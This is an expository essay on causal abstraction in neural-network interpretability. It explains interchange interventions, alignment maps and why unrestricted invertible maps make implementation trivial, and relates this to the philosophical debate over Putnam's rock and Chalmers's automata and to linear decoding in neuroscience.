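# How unrestricted alignment maps make causal abstraction trivial

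## Comparing a neural network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a few named variables, changes the value of one and works out the new output. The researcher then makes the matching change inside the network and checks whether its output changes in the same way. The framework is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into something a person can follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, since anyone with the weights can reproduce every number it computes. However, those numbers don't help a person understand the network.

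To make a "matching" change, researchers need a translation between the network's numbers and the algorithm's variables, because nothing inside a network is labeled. Most researchers use linear functions for the translation. Some restriction is necessary. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network passes the test for any algorithm if the translation can be any invertible function.

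### Hidden states and causal models

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's vector of activations is called a hidden state, and each entry is the activation of one unit, or neuron. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes one hidden state for each token position. Toy networks in this literature often have 16 units per layer, while the language model BERT has 768.

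The standard toy problem is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have long used versions of the task to test relational reasoning in infants and other animals. The natural way to solve it is to compare the items within each pair, store the two results, and then compare those results.

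To run experiments on this algorithm, we write it as a causal model, which is a set of variables that can depend on one another. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from other variables. Here, $E_1$ is True if the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, $E_2$ is True if the inputs $x_3$ and $x_4$ are equal, and the output $Y$ depends on $E_1$ and $E_2$. The model forms a small tree when drawn as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it.

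An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If a researcher fixes $E_2$ to True, $x_3$ and $x_4$ no longer affect $Y$, and $Y$ equals $E_1$.

Two algorithms that compute the same function give the same outputs on ordinary runs, so telling them apart requires interventions. For example, a rival to the tree could store a copy of $x_1$ as its only intermediate variable and do all the comparing in the final step. Like the tree, it gives the right answer on every input. Suppose both algorithms run on (1, 1, 0, 1), but with the intermediate variable ($E_1$ in the tree, the copy of $x_1$ in the rival) replaced by the value it takes on (0, 0, 1, 1). In the tree, $E_1$ is True on both inputs, so the output stays False. In the rival, the copy changes from 1 to 0, so the final step finds both pairs unequal and the output becomes True. Sutter, Minder and colleagues test networks against these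 two algorithms and a third, which stores only the left-hand equality.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its units are the variables, and its weights and non-linear function define the mechanisms. A researcher can therefore intervene on a network in the same sense, by overwriting some activations during a run and then running the later layers.

### Swapping a value between two runs

The replacement just described, where the new value comes from a run on a different input, is called an interchange intervention. The input to the main run is the base, and the input to the run that produces the new value is the source. In neural networks, this operation is often called activation patching.

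Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), and the interchange intervention is on $E_1$. On the base, $E_1$ is True and $E_2$ is False, so the algorithm outputs False. On the source, $E_1$ is False and $E_2$ is True, so it also outputs False. The intervention replaces the base's $E_1$ with the source's, which is False. Now $E_1$ and $E_2$ are equal, so the algorithm outputs True instead of False.

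For the network side, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to run by hand. With objects coded as 0 or 1, its first hidden layer is

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

The sum $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

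$$y = \max\big(0,\; |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big),$$

where $y = 0$ stands for True and anything positive for False. If exactly one pair matches, $y$ is 0.01. Otherwise it is 0.

The obvious guess is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together correspond to $E_1$. The hidden state is (0, 0, 0, 1) on the base input and (0, 1, 0, 0) on the source input. Copying the first two entries of the source state into the base state gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Both $d_1$ and $d_2$ are then 1, so $y$ is 0 and the network outputs True, as the algorithm did.

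One successful intervention is weak evidence, so the test covers many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The table shows the calculation for five pairs, first with $E_1$ assigned to $h_1$ and $h_2$, then with $E_1$ assigned to $h_1$ alone, which is a worse guess.

| Base | Source | Algorithm, $E_1$ swapped | Network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ swapped | Network, only $h_1$ swapped |
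|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | True | True | False |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | True | True | True |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | True | True | False |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | True | True | True |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | False | False | False |
| **IIA** | | | **5/5** | **3/5** |

Over all 256 possible pairs, the good guess scores 100% and the bad one 69%. The 69% is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning $E_1$ to a unit that affects nothing would still give an IIA of 50% on this task. Swapping that unit would never change the network's output, and in half of all pairs the algorithm's output does not change either, because the base and the source have the same $E_1$.

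IIA also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. If every source is identical to its base, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note. The score compares only outputs, so it does not directly check whether the swapped activations represent $E_1$.

### Alignment maps

In the hand-built network each intermediate variable has its own units. Trained networks seldom oblige. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network of two hidden units that computes logical AND. The inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1. The algorithm copies $p$ into $V_1$ and $q$ into $V_2$, and outputs True if both are 1. The network computes, to two decimals,

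$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four inputs right.

With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1), replacing the base's value of $V_1$ with the source's sets both of the algorithm's variables to 1, so it outputs True. In the network, the base's hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's is (0.60, 1.28). If $h_1$ stands for $V_1$, the swap gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs False. Swapping $h_2$ instead gives a sum of 0.94 and the network again outputs False, so neither unit can stand for $V_1$.

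But the network has lost nothing. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden state is just the input vector turned through 20°. Turning it back gives new coordinates:

$$z_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = p, \qquad z_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = q.$$

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's $z_1$ with the source's gives (1, 1), which maps back to the hidden state (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the network outputs True. The same swap succeeds on every other pair, so IIA is 100%. The earlier attempt failed because it was restricted to single units.

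The alignment map, usually written $\phi$, is the function that re-describes the hidden state. An interchange intervention through an alignment map first applies $\phi$ to the hidden states of the base and the source. It then replaces the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's, applies the inverse $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network. The map must be invertible so that each set of new coordinates converts back to exactly one hidden state.

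In the AND network, one can read the right rotation off the weights. For trained networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent. In the first layer of networks trained on hierarchical equality, the best match for $E_1$ and $E_2$ from a brute-force search over groups of neurons had an IIA of 60%, while a learned rotation reached 100%. So it is hard to find good matches in trained networks without changing coordinates.

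### What counts as an abstraction

IIA measures the degree to which a neural network and an algorithm agree. The theory behind it includes more than one definition of perfect agreement, and these definitions differ in how much re-description they permit.

The strictest in common use is constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2019. Call the network $L$ (low-level) and the algorithm $H$ (high-level). Each variable $X$ of the algorithm gets a group of units $\Pi_X$ and a function $\pi_X$ that turns the activations of that group into a value of $X$. Groups may not overlap, and some units may belong to no group. Together the functions $\pi_X$ give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction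 of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}.$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. The two results must be equal. The hand-built network meets this standard with $\Pi_{E_1} = \{h_1, h_2\}$ and a map $\pi_{E_1}$ that returns True when the two activations are equal.

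For intermediate variables, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the functions $\pi_X$ by stipulation. They run the network and the algorithm on the same input, and let $\pi_X$ map the activations in the group assigned to $X$ to the value $X$ has in the algorithm. This fails when two inputs give the same activations but different values of $X$. For example, if $E_1$ is assigned to $h_1$ alone, the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give $h_1 = 0$, but $E_1$ is True for one and False for the other, and no function can return both values. If the activations differ for every input, the stipulation always works, and the only thing left to test is whether the later layers respond in the right way.

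Distributed abstraction does not require separate groups of neurons. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' version, an invertible map first converts each layer's hidden state into new coordinates, which are then divided into non-overlapping groups. The rotated AND network has a distributed abstraction to the algorithm but no constructive one.

Both definitions, applied in full, cover more interventions than anyone can run, because an activation can be any real number. A researcher could set $h_1$ to 7.3, for example, which no input produces. In practice, researchers test what Sutter, Minder and colleagues call input-restricted abstraction, where every value they write into the network or the algorithm must come from a run on some actual input, possibly a run that includes swaps itself. This restriction is sensible, since it is unclear what 7.3 should correspond to in the algorithm. However, the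 test does not check how the network behaves in states that such runs never reach.

The last definition adds a parameter, the class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted alignment maps. The algorithm is a $\mathcal{V}$-abstraction of the network if, under some map in $\mathcal{V}$, every input-restricted intervention gives matching results in the network and the algorithm. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the identity map, the algorithm's variables must correspond to separate groups of neurons. If it contains the rotations, the definition suits the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their hidden states. $\mathcal{V}$ can also include non-linear maps, or even every invertible function. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same parameter in their account of what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to implement a computation. Widening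 $\mathcal{V}$ can let more algorithms qualify, but never fewer, because every map that worked before is still available.

### The same test on a language model

Hierarchical equality suits small networks. For language models, the usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

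Sutter, Minder and colleagues use an algorithm for this task with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as in the sentence about Mary and John, or ABAB, as when Mary does the giving. The algorithm outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Suppose the base is the sentence above and the source is "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice gave a ball to". The swap sets the variable to ABAB, so the algorithm outputs the base's second name, John. The language model must also switch from Mary to John after the corresponding swap in its hidden state. If it answers "Tom", the swap has carried over a name along with the order, and the pair counts as a failure.

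### An invertible map that should give pause

These definitions don't specify what belongs in $\mathcal{V}$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues deliberately left this open because they worried that the linear representation hypothesis is too restrictive to build into the theory. They preferred to treat any particular way of decomposing a network as an empirical hypothesis.

That freedom admits circuits that look nothing like the tree algorithm, such as one from Geiger, Harding and Icard that solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether $x_1 = x_2$, and $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on it. No variable records whether $x_3 = x_4$.

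We can re-describe the pair $(D_1, D_2)$ as $(D_1,\; D_1 = D_2)$. This map is invertible, since applying it twice gives back the original pair. The new second coordinate is True exactly when $x_3 = x_4$, so the two coordinates match $E_1$ and $E_2$. The earlier base (1, 1, 0, 1) has $D_1$ True and $D_2$ False, so its new coordinates are (True, False). The first coordinate of the source (0, 1, 1, 1) is False, so swapping it into the base gives (False, False). Inverting the map then gives $D_1$ False and $D_2$ True, and the circuit outputs True, as the tree algorithm does.

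The same happens on every pair, so IIA is 100%. The swap works because the second coordinate depends on both variables. To change $D_1$ while holding "$D_1 = D_2$" fixed, the inverse map has to flip $D_2$ as well, which the output copies. The map therefore lets a change to $D_1$ alter the output, even though $D_1$ has no effect on it in the circuit. No linear map can do this here, so a researcher who allows only linear maps would report that the circuit does not implement the tree, which most people would consider correct.

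But researchers add the restriction to linear maps themselves. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the choice of a class of maps reflects assumptions about how networks encode information. Researchers hoped to learn from the test, among other things, how networks encode information.

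## Early arguments that any physical system computes anything

Philosophers of mind encountered a version of this problem long before the 2025 theorem. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a simple model of a computer, with a finite list of states and a rule giving the next state for each. Putnam was attacking computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right kind of computation. If a rock implements every computation, this view implies that rocks have minds, and saying that a brain implements a particular computation is uninformative.

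### Putnam's rock

Putnam follows a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, as Chalmers explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), but three minutes are enough to show the method.

Putnam first assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Let $s_1$ be the set of total states the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, $s_2$ the set for the next minute, and $s_3$ the set for the minute after that. Since no total state recurs, the three sets do not overlap.

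Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other, so that a three-step run reads A, B, A. If we label the disjunction "$s_1$ or $s_3$" as A and $s_2$ as B, the rock also passes through A, B and A. Another automaton might move from P to Q and stay there. The rock matches this one if we label $s_1$ as P and "$s_2$ or $s_3$" as Q.

| Time | Rock's state | First automaton | Second automaton |
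|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | $s_1$ | A | P |
| 12:01–12:02 | $s_2$ | B | Q |
| 12:02–12:03 | $s_3$ | A | Q |

The same three minutes of the same rock match both automata. The method works just as well for longer runs and more complicated automata.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim with a simpler argument. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that a typical wall contains more than $10^{25}$ atoms, all moving, but adds that a skeptic could reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Putnam's argument is stronger on this point because it includes a method for finding the pattern.

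### Why the labels always fit

Putnam's construction works for any rock that keeps changing, for two reasons. First, we may group the rock's states however we like, after we know which states it passes through. Second, the labels have to fit only the run that actually happened.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "$s_1$ or $s_3$" is not a real physical state, because it is hard to draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Disjunctions are also common in real computers, where, as Sprevak points out, a single computational state can correspond to electrical signals in several different places. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, "$E_1$ is False" is also a disjunction, because $(h_1, h_2)$ can be either (0, 1) or (1, 0) when the first pair does not match.

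Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define their functions $\pi_X$ in much the same way as Putnam defines his labels. Their definition relies on the network's activations being different for every input, just as Putnam's relies on the rock never repeating a state. Unlike Putnam, they then intervene on the network to see whether the labels still predict what it does.

### One run is not enough

Chalmers's first reply to Putnam is that an implementation has to support counterfactuals. If the automaton moves from A to B, then the physical system must move to a state labeled B whenever it is in a state labeled A, however it got there, and not just on one occasion.

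The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, its transitions are not reliable. If it had been a trillionth of a degree warmer at noon, it might have passed through entirely different states, which Putnam's labels don't cover. Putnam argued that the rock's state at one time determines the next, but his argument assumes that we also know every outside influence on the rock during the next interval. Chalmers considers this illegitimate because the earlier state is supposed to determine the next one by itself.

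Second, an automaton usually has states that a given run never visits. Suppose the first automaton has a third state, C, which leads to A. The run A, B, A never reaches C, so no state of the rock is labeled C, and nothing about the rock reflects the rule that C leads to A. Putnam has matched the rock only to a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states from a single run.

Surprisingly, Chalmers then shows that a slightly better rock meets both requirements. It needs a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. Even marks on a rock can serve as a dial. For the automaton with the rules A→B, B→A and C→A, we can label the combinations of clock and dial like this:

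| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | A | B | A |

If the dial is actually at 1, the second row describes what would have happened if it had been at 2. In both rows, every state reliably leads to the right successor. If further states were missing, we could add more dial positions. The clock has to keep going, or its last state will have no successor. So any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this type, including its counterfactual transitions.

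Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. From any starting state, they follow a single path that eventually loops.

### Adding inputs

Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it lacks the right ones. But he argued that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior. This would still be a serious problem for functionalism, which, unlike behaviorism, is supposed to make mental states depend on what happens between input and output.

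One machine outputs zero for any number it receives. A second machine tests whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step of the calculation and at the end, whatever the answer. We can't tell the two machines apart from the outside, yet most people would say that only the second tests for primes.

Chalmers also finds a way around the requirement that a system get counterfactuals right. This requirement seems to help because a system that runs through a fixed sequence of states won't respond correctly to inputs it didn't receive. His construction adds a dial and an input memory to the first machine. The memory enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. If it records that the machine received 7 and then ran for three steps, the label for that state is whatever state the prime tester would be in at that point. Every further input creates a new record with its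 own label, so the labels never conflict. The dial covers any states that the tester can't reach from its starting state. With these additions and labels, the first machine implements the prime tester even though it only outputs zero.

Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it. The result matters for neural networks because a layer that gives every input a different hidden state is an input memory in this sense.

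### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers's solution is to require more structure inside the states. The state of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) has several components, $[S^1, S^2, \ldots, S^n]$. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the inputs and the previous values of all the components. To implement a CSA, a physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the components, with each part in its own region of space. The rules must hold for every combination of values.

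These components play the same role as the variables of a causal model. Geiger and colleagues note that CSAs fit easily into their framework for this reason. An interchange intervention on $E_1$ tests one of Chalmers's combinations, since it combines the source's value of $E_1$ with the base's value of $E_2$.

The requirement rules out the simple input memory, even if every part of the system has one. Take a CSA with two components, where the first becomes True if both previously had the same value and False otherwise. Suppose each physical part just adds the latest input to its own record, and that the first part's record currently counts as True. Its next record must then count as True if the second component is True, and as False if the second component is False. But the first part's record doesn't depend on the second part, so its next record is the same in both cases and can't count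 as both True and False.

A false implementation is still possible if every part copies the records of all the other parts at every step. Each record then contains enough information to determine the right label. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times longer. Chalmers points out that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe.

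This is a good reply to the worry that rocks have minds, but it's weaker for short computations, since three components over two steps need records only nine times as long. Chalmers agrees that even the gigantic systems should not count as implementations. As possible remedies, he suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition or requiring that the states be causally relevant to what the system does, but he doesn't work out either one.

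### What makes the parts independent

This account depends mainly on the requirement of separate regions. Without it, CSAs are no harder to implement than ordinary automata. Sprevak encodes a CSA's state as a single number by using the component values as exponents of primes. The state [2, 1] becomes $2^2 \times 3^1 = 12$, and [1, 2] becomes $2^1 \times 3^2 = 18$. No information is lost, so we can treat the CSA as an ordinary automaton whose states are these numbers.

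Suppose a physical system implements the ordinary automaton. We can say that the first component has the value 2 whenever the number of the system's state has exactly two factors of 2, and recover the second component from the factors of 3. Chalmers gives a general version of this argument and concludes that components lose their meaning if each can be an arbitrary function of the system's whole state.

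But requiring separate regions is too strict for trained neural networks. The rotated AND network would fail Chalmers's test, because each of the algorithm's variables depends on both hidden units. Chalmers recognized that the condition might be too strong. In a computer with virtual memory, for example, a variable's value can move from one physical location to another. Sprevak adds that a system could store different components as different frequencies in the same place, as AM radio does with its signals.

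Sprevak also argues that the condition is too weak. Take several neighboring regions of a physical object. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton we like. If we can also label whatever crosses the borders as the inputs and outputs that the regions exchange, then the whole object implements any CSA. I find this less convincing than the clock-and-dial result, because

Sprevak says that the labels could be made to support counterfactuals but does not construct such labels, and the original argument about the rock failed at this step. Still, Sprevak is right that "independent parts" needs a definition, and calls Chalmers's condition a promissory note until someone supplies one.

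### Other replies

Some philosophers questioned whether counterfactuals should matter at all. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period. Chalmers also mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a brain connection that is currently idle changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, but it seems odd that this could change what the person is experiencing now. These arguments are about consciousness. Understanding how a neural network works requires knowing how it would respond to changes, which a trace doesn't show.

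Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop walls from running WordStar, but objects that computation would still depend on an observer who interprets physical states as symbols. Chalmers replies that an observer can choose which computation to ask about, but whether the system implements it is an objective matter. The same system can implement several computations, just as a computer can run several programs. The philosopher Oron Shagrir considers this a bigger problem than Chalmers does, because if the right computation is enough for a mind, one system might have several minds at once.

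Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that implementation can be informative even if every system implements every computation. Once the context picks out a particular way of labeling the system, the claim that it implements a particular computation is still substantial. Putnam's argument about the rock is much less impressive if we have to choose the labels before the rock goes through its states.

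Researchers who use causal abstraction usually look for the map after training the network, and they let it mix units that Chalmers would have kept apart. But they can't add a dial or an input memory to make the labels fit, and the network's unchanged later layers must produce the output that the algorithm predicts after every intervention. Chalmers left open how far we can relax the condition of separate regions without readmitting false implementations. For neural networks, the question is whether a free choice of map still makes implementation trivial when the causal and counterfactual tests remain in place.

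## Linear decoding as a test of representation in neuroscience

In the 2000s, neuroscientists faced a version of the problem of free maps with decoders, statistical models that predict what a person or animal is looking at from recordings of its brain activity. A decoder's success doesn't by itself show that the recorded brain area represents what the decoder predicts. The retina's output already contains whatever visual information the brain will use, because later areas can lose information about an image but can't add any. A powerful enough decoder could therefore name the people in a photograph from retinal activity alone, yet nobody thinks that the retina represents who they are.

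The format of visual information changes between the retina and later areas. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) describes the information in the retina as "badly formatted" for recognizing objects. Researchers usually make this precise by restricting the decoder to a linear readout. Information is explicit in a brain area if a linear readout can recover it, and otherwise at most implicit. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. This is roughly what one downstream neuron can do with its synapses in a single step.

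Researchers distrusted stronger decoders from early on. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that the results of a non-linear decoder may reflect the decoder's tuning rather than the neurons' tuning (quoted in Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017, *Decoding the Brain*).

### The exclusive-or

Suppose two neurons have activities $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is 1 if the activities differ and 0 if they are the same. A linear readout with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$ outputs 1 when $w_1a + w_2b > t$. To compute the exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

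$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t.$$

The four conditions come from the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in that order. Adding the second and third gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work. If we draw the four inputs as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

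Now add a third neuron whose activity is the product $ab$. The readout $a + b - 2ab$, with a threshold of 0.5, gets every case right:

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a + b - 2ab$ | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third neuron adds no information, because $a$ and $b$ already determine $ab$, but it makes the exclusive-or explicit. A non-linear decoder could compute the product itself, so it would succeed on both populations and fail to distinguish them.

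The first layer of the hand-built network for hierarchical equality makes the same kind of change. $E_1$ depends on the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no linear readout can recover it from them, but a linear readout can recover it from $h_1 + h_2$.

However, the third neuron makes much more than the exclusive-or decodable. The four points no longer lie in one plane, so a linear readout can now reproduce any of the 16 ways of labeling them with 0s and 1s. With $n$ neurons, a linear readout can produce every possible labeling of $n + 1$ activity patterns, unless the patterns all lie in one hyperplane. Linear decodability is therefore an easy test to pass when there are hundreds of neurons and only a handful of stimuli. It becomes harder when the decoder has to work across a lot of variation in the stimuli.

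### Untangling objects

Each glimpse of a scene produces a pattern of activity in the retina's output cells, of which there are about a million. That pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per cell. DiCarlo and Cox explain object recognition by imagining a world with two faces, Joe and Sam. As Joe's face turns, moves or changes size, the point travels over a curved surface called Joe's object manifold. Sam's face has its own manifold. The two surfaces are like sheets of paper crumpled together. They don't cross, so the retina's activity contains the information about who is present, but no flat boundary separates the two surfaces.

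In primates, visual information then passes through a series of areas called the ventral stream, from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. DiCarlo and Cox propose that each stage partly flattens the manifolds and pulls them apart, until a linear readout can separate them.

Their main evidence is an experiment in which linear classifiers identified an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons, within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing. The classifiers succeeded even though the objects varied in position and size. Non-linear classifiers did not do much better. The same linear classifiers failed on a V1 population of equal size, so the classifier itself is unlikely to explain the success in IT. Matching the sizes was important because, as *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* points out,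 whether manifolds are separable depends on the number of neurons as well as on the manifolds' shapes. However, the V1 neurons were simulated, so the experiment did not compare two recorded areas.

An untangled representation can keep information about more than an object's identity. On the textbook view, an ideal IT neuron responds to its preferred object in the same way wherever the object appears, which would shrink each manifold to a single point and discard pose and position. DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 neurons that tolerate such changes only partly, as real IT neurons do. The manifolds were flat and lined up with each other, so linear readouts could recover pose as well as identity. They built this tuning into the simulation and did not know how to produce it from real images. One of their suggestions resembles the product neuron. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina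 has output cells, which spreads the same information over more dimensions.

*From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (2025) analyzed 93 neurons in area V2 of two monkeys that saw eight stimuli, one for each combination of three binary features. Linear classifiers recovered all three features with accuracies above 75% (chance is 50%). Eight patterns are easy to separate in 93 dimensions, so the accuracies alone are weak evidence that V2 has a special format for these features. The angles between the directions that best separated each feature are more informative. They were closer to right angles than the angles between random directions would be, so the three features were represented along largely separate directions.

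### Decodable information that the brain may not use

Ritchie and colleagues use "decoder's dictum" to mean the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false even for linear decoders. A linear classifier resembles a downstream neuron in form, but training sets its weights to exploit any difference between the experimental conditions. The brain may rely on some other difference, or on none.

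Most of their examples come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In V1, neurons that respond to lines of the same orientation sit together in columns. A typical voxel is too coarse to resolve these columns, yet linear classifiers can still use V1 voxels to identify the orientation a person is seeing. Researchers disagree about why. Each voxel might happen to contain slightly more columns of one orientation, or the classifier might depend on biases in V1's map of the visual field or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even though V1 certainly represents orientation, nobody can say whether the classifier is using that representation.

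Decoding accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which area represents a feature. Area V5/MT+ specializes in motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in V1. But when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI in 2009, they reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Decoding can also miss a feature that an area represents. Single-neuron recordings show that cells in some face-selective areas of the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the animal sees, but a 2015 study by Dubois and colleagues could not decode this from fMRI.

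These problems are partly due to fMRI rather than linear decoding, since someone who records from individual neurons, or from every unit of an artificial network, doesn't have to worry about voxels. But better measurements can't show that anything downstream uses the information. A more modest interpretation of decoding avoids this problem. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), decoding can reveal whether information is present in a format that the decoder can exploit, which leaves open what the brain does with it. Researchers who train probes on language models face the same problem, because later layers may not use the information that a probe can decode.

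Another reply is to connect decoding with behavior. Williams and colleagues (2007) asked people to tell shapes apart in an fMRI scanner. The researchers could decode the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding worked when participants answered correctly and failed when they answered incorrectly. In the early areas, decoding did not depend on whether the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the later area guided the answers.

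Ritchie and colleagues think this evidence is useful but not enough, because an area can carry information that correlates with what drives behavior without itself driving behavior. They would rather see a psychological model that predicts behavior from the arrangement of activity patterns. For example, Carlson and Ritchie found that people categorized an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from a linear classifier's boundary. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, predicts this because evidence further from the boundary makes the choice easier.

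I think this is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it has the same weakness. If an unused area received a copy of the evidence, its distances would predict reaction times just as well. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the activity and see whether the behavior changes. This is difficult in a brain but routine in an artificial network with interchange interventions.

### How flexible the map should be

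Researchers who want to restrict the map disagree about whether it should be linear. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) discuss maps between brain activity and a set of features, such as labels like "face" or the activations of an artificial network. They list three common arguments for linear maps: the maps make feature sets easier to compare, have weights that are easier to interpret, and approximate what a downstream brain area could read. They reply that the choice of map should depend on the research goal, and that many goals don't require linearity.

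Any map that predicts data it was not fitted to is good enough for finding out whether V1 contains any information about a scene someone is imagining, for predicting whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease, or for building a simulated brain to try out experiments on.

Ivanova and colleagues do agree that the map needs limited power when the goal is to compare two sets of features. Suppose we want to know whether an early or a late layer of an artificial vision network better predicts activity in IT. A powerful map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, so the two layers would score about the same. Asking which of several algorithms a network implements is also a comparison, so their argument supports some limit on alignment maps too.

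They add that "linear or non-linear" is a crude way to set the limit, and propose estimating a map's complexity instead. For instance, a linear map from 1,000 voxels to 1,000 features has a million weights, while a non-linear curve may have only two or three parameters.

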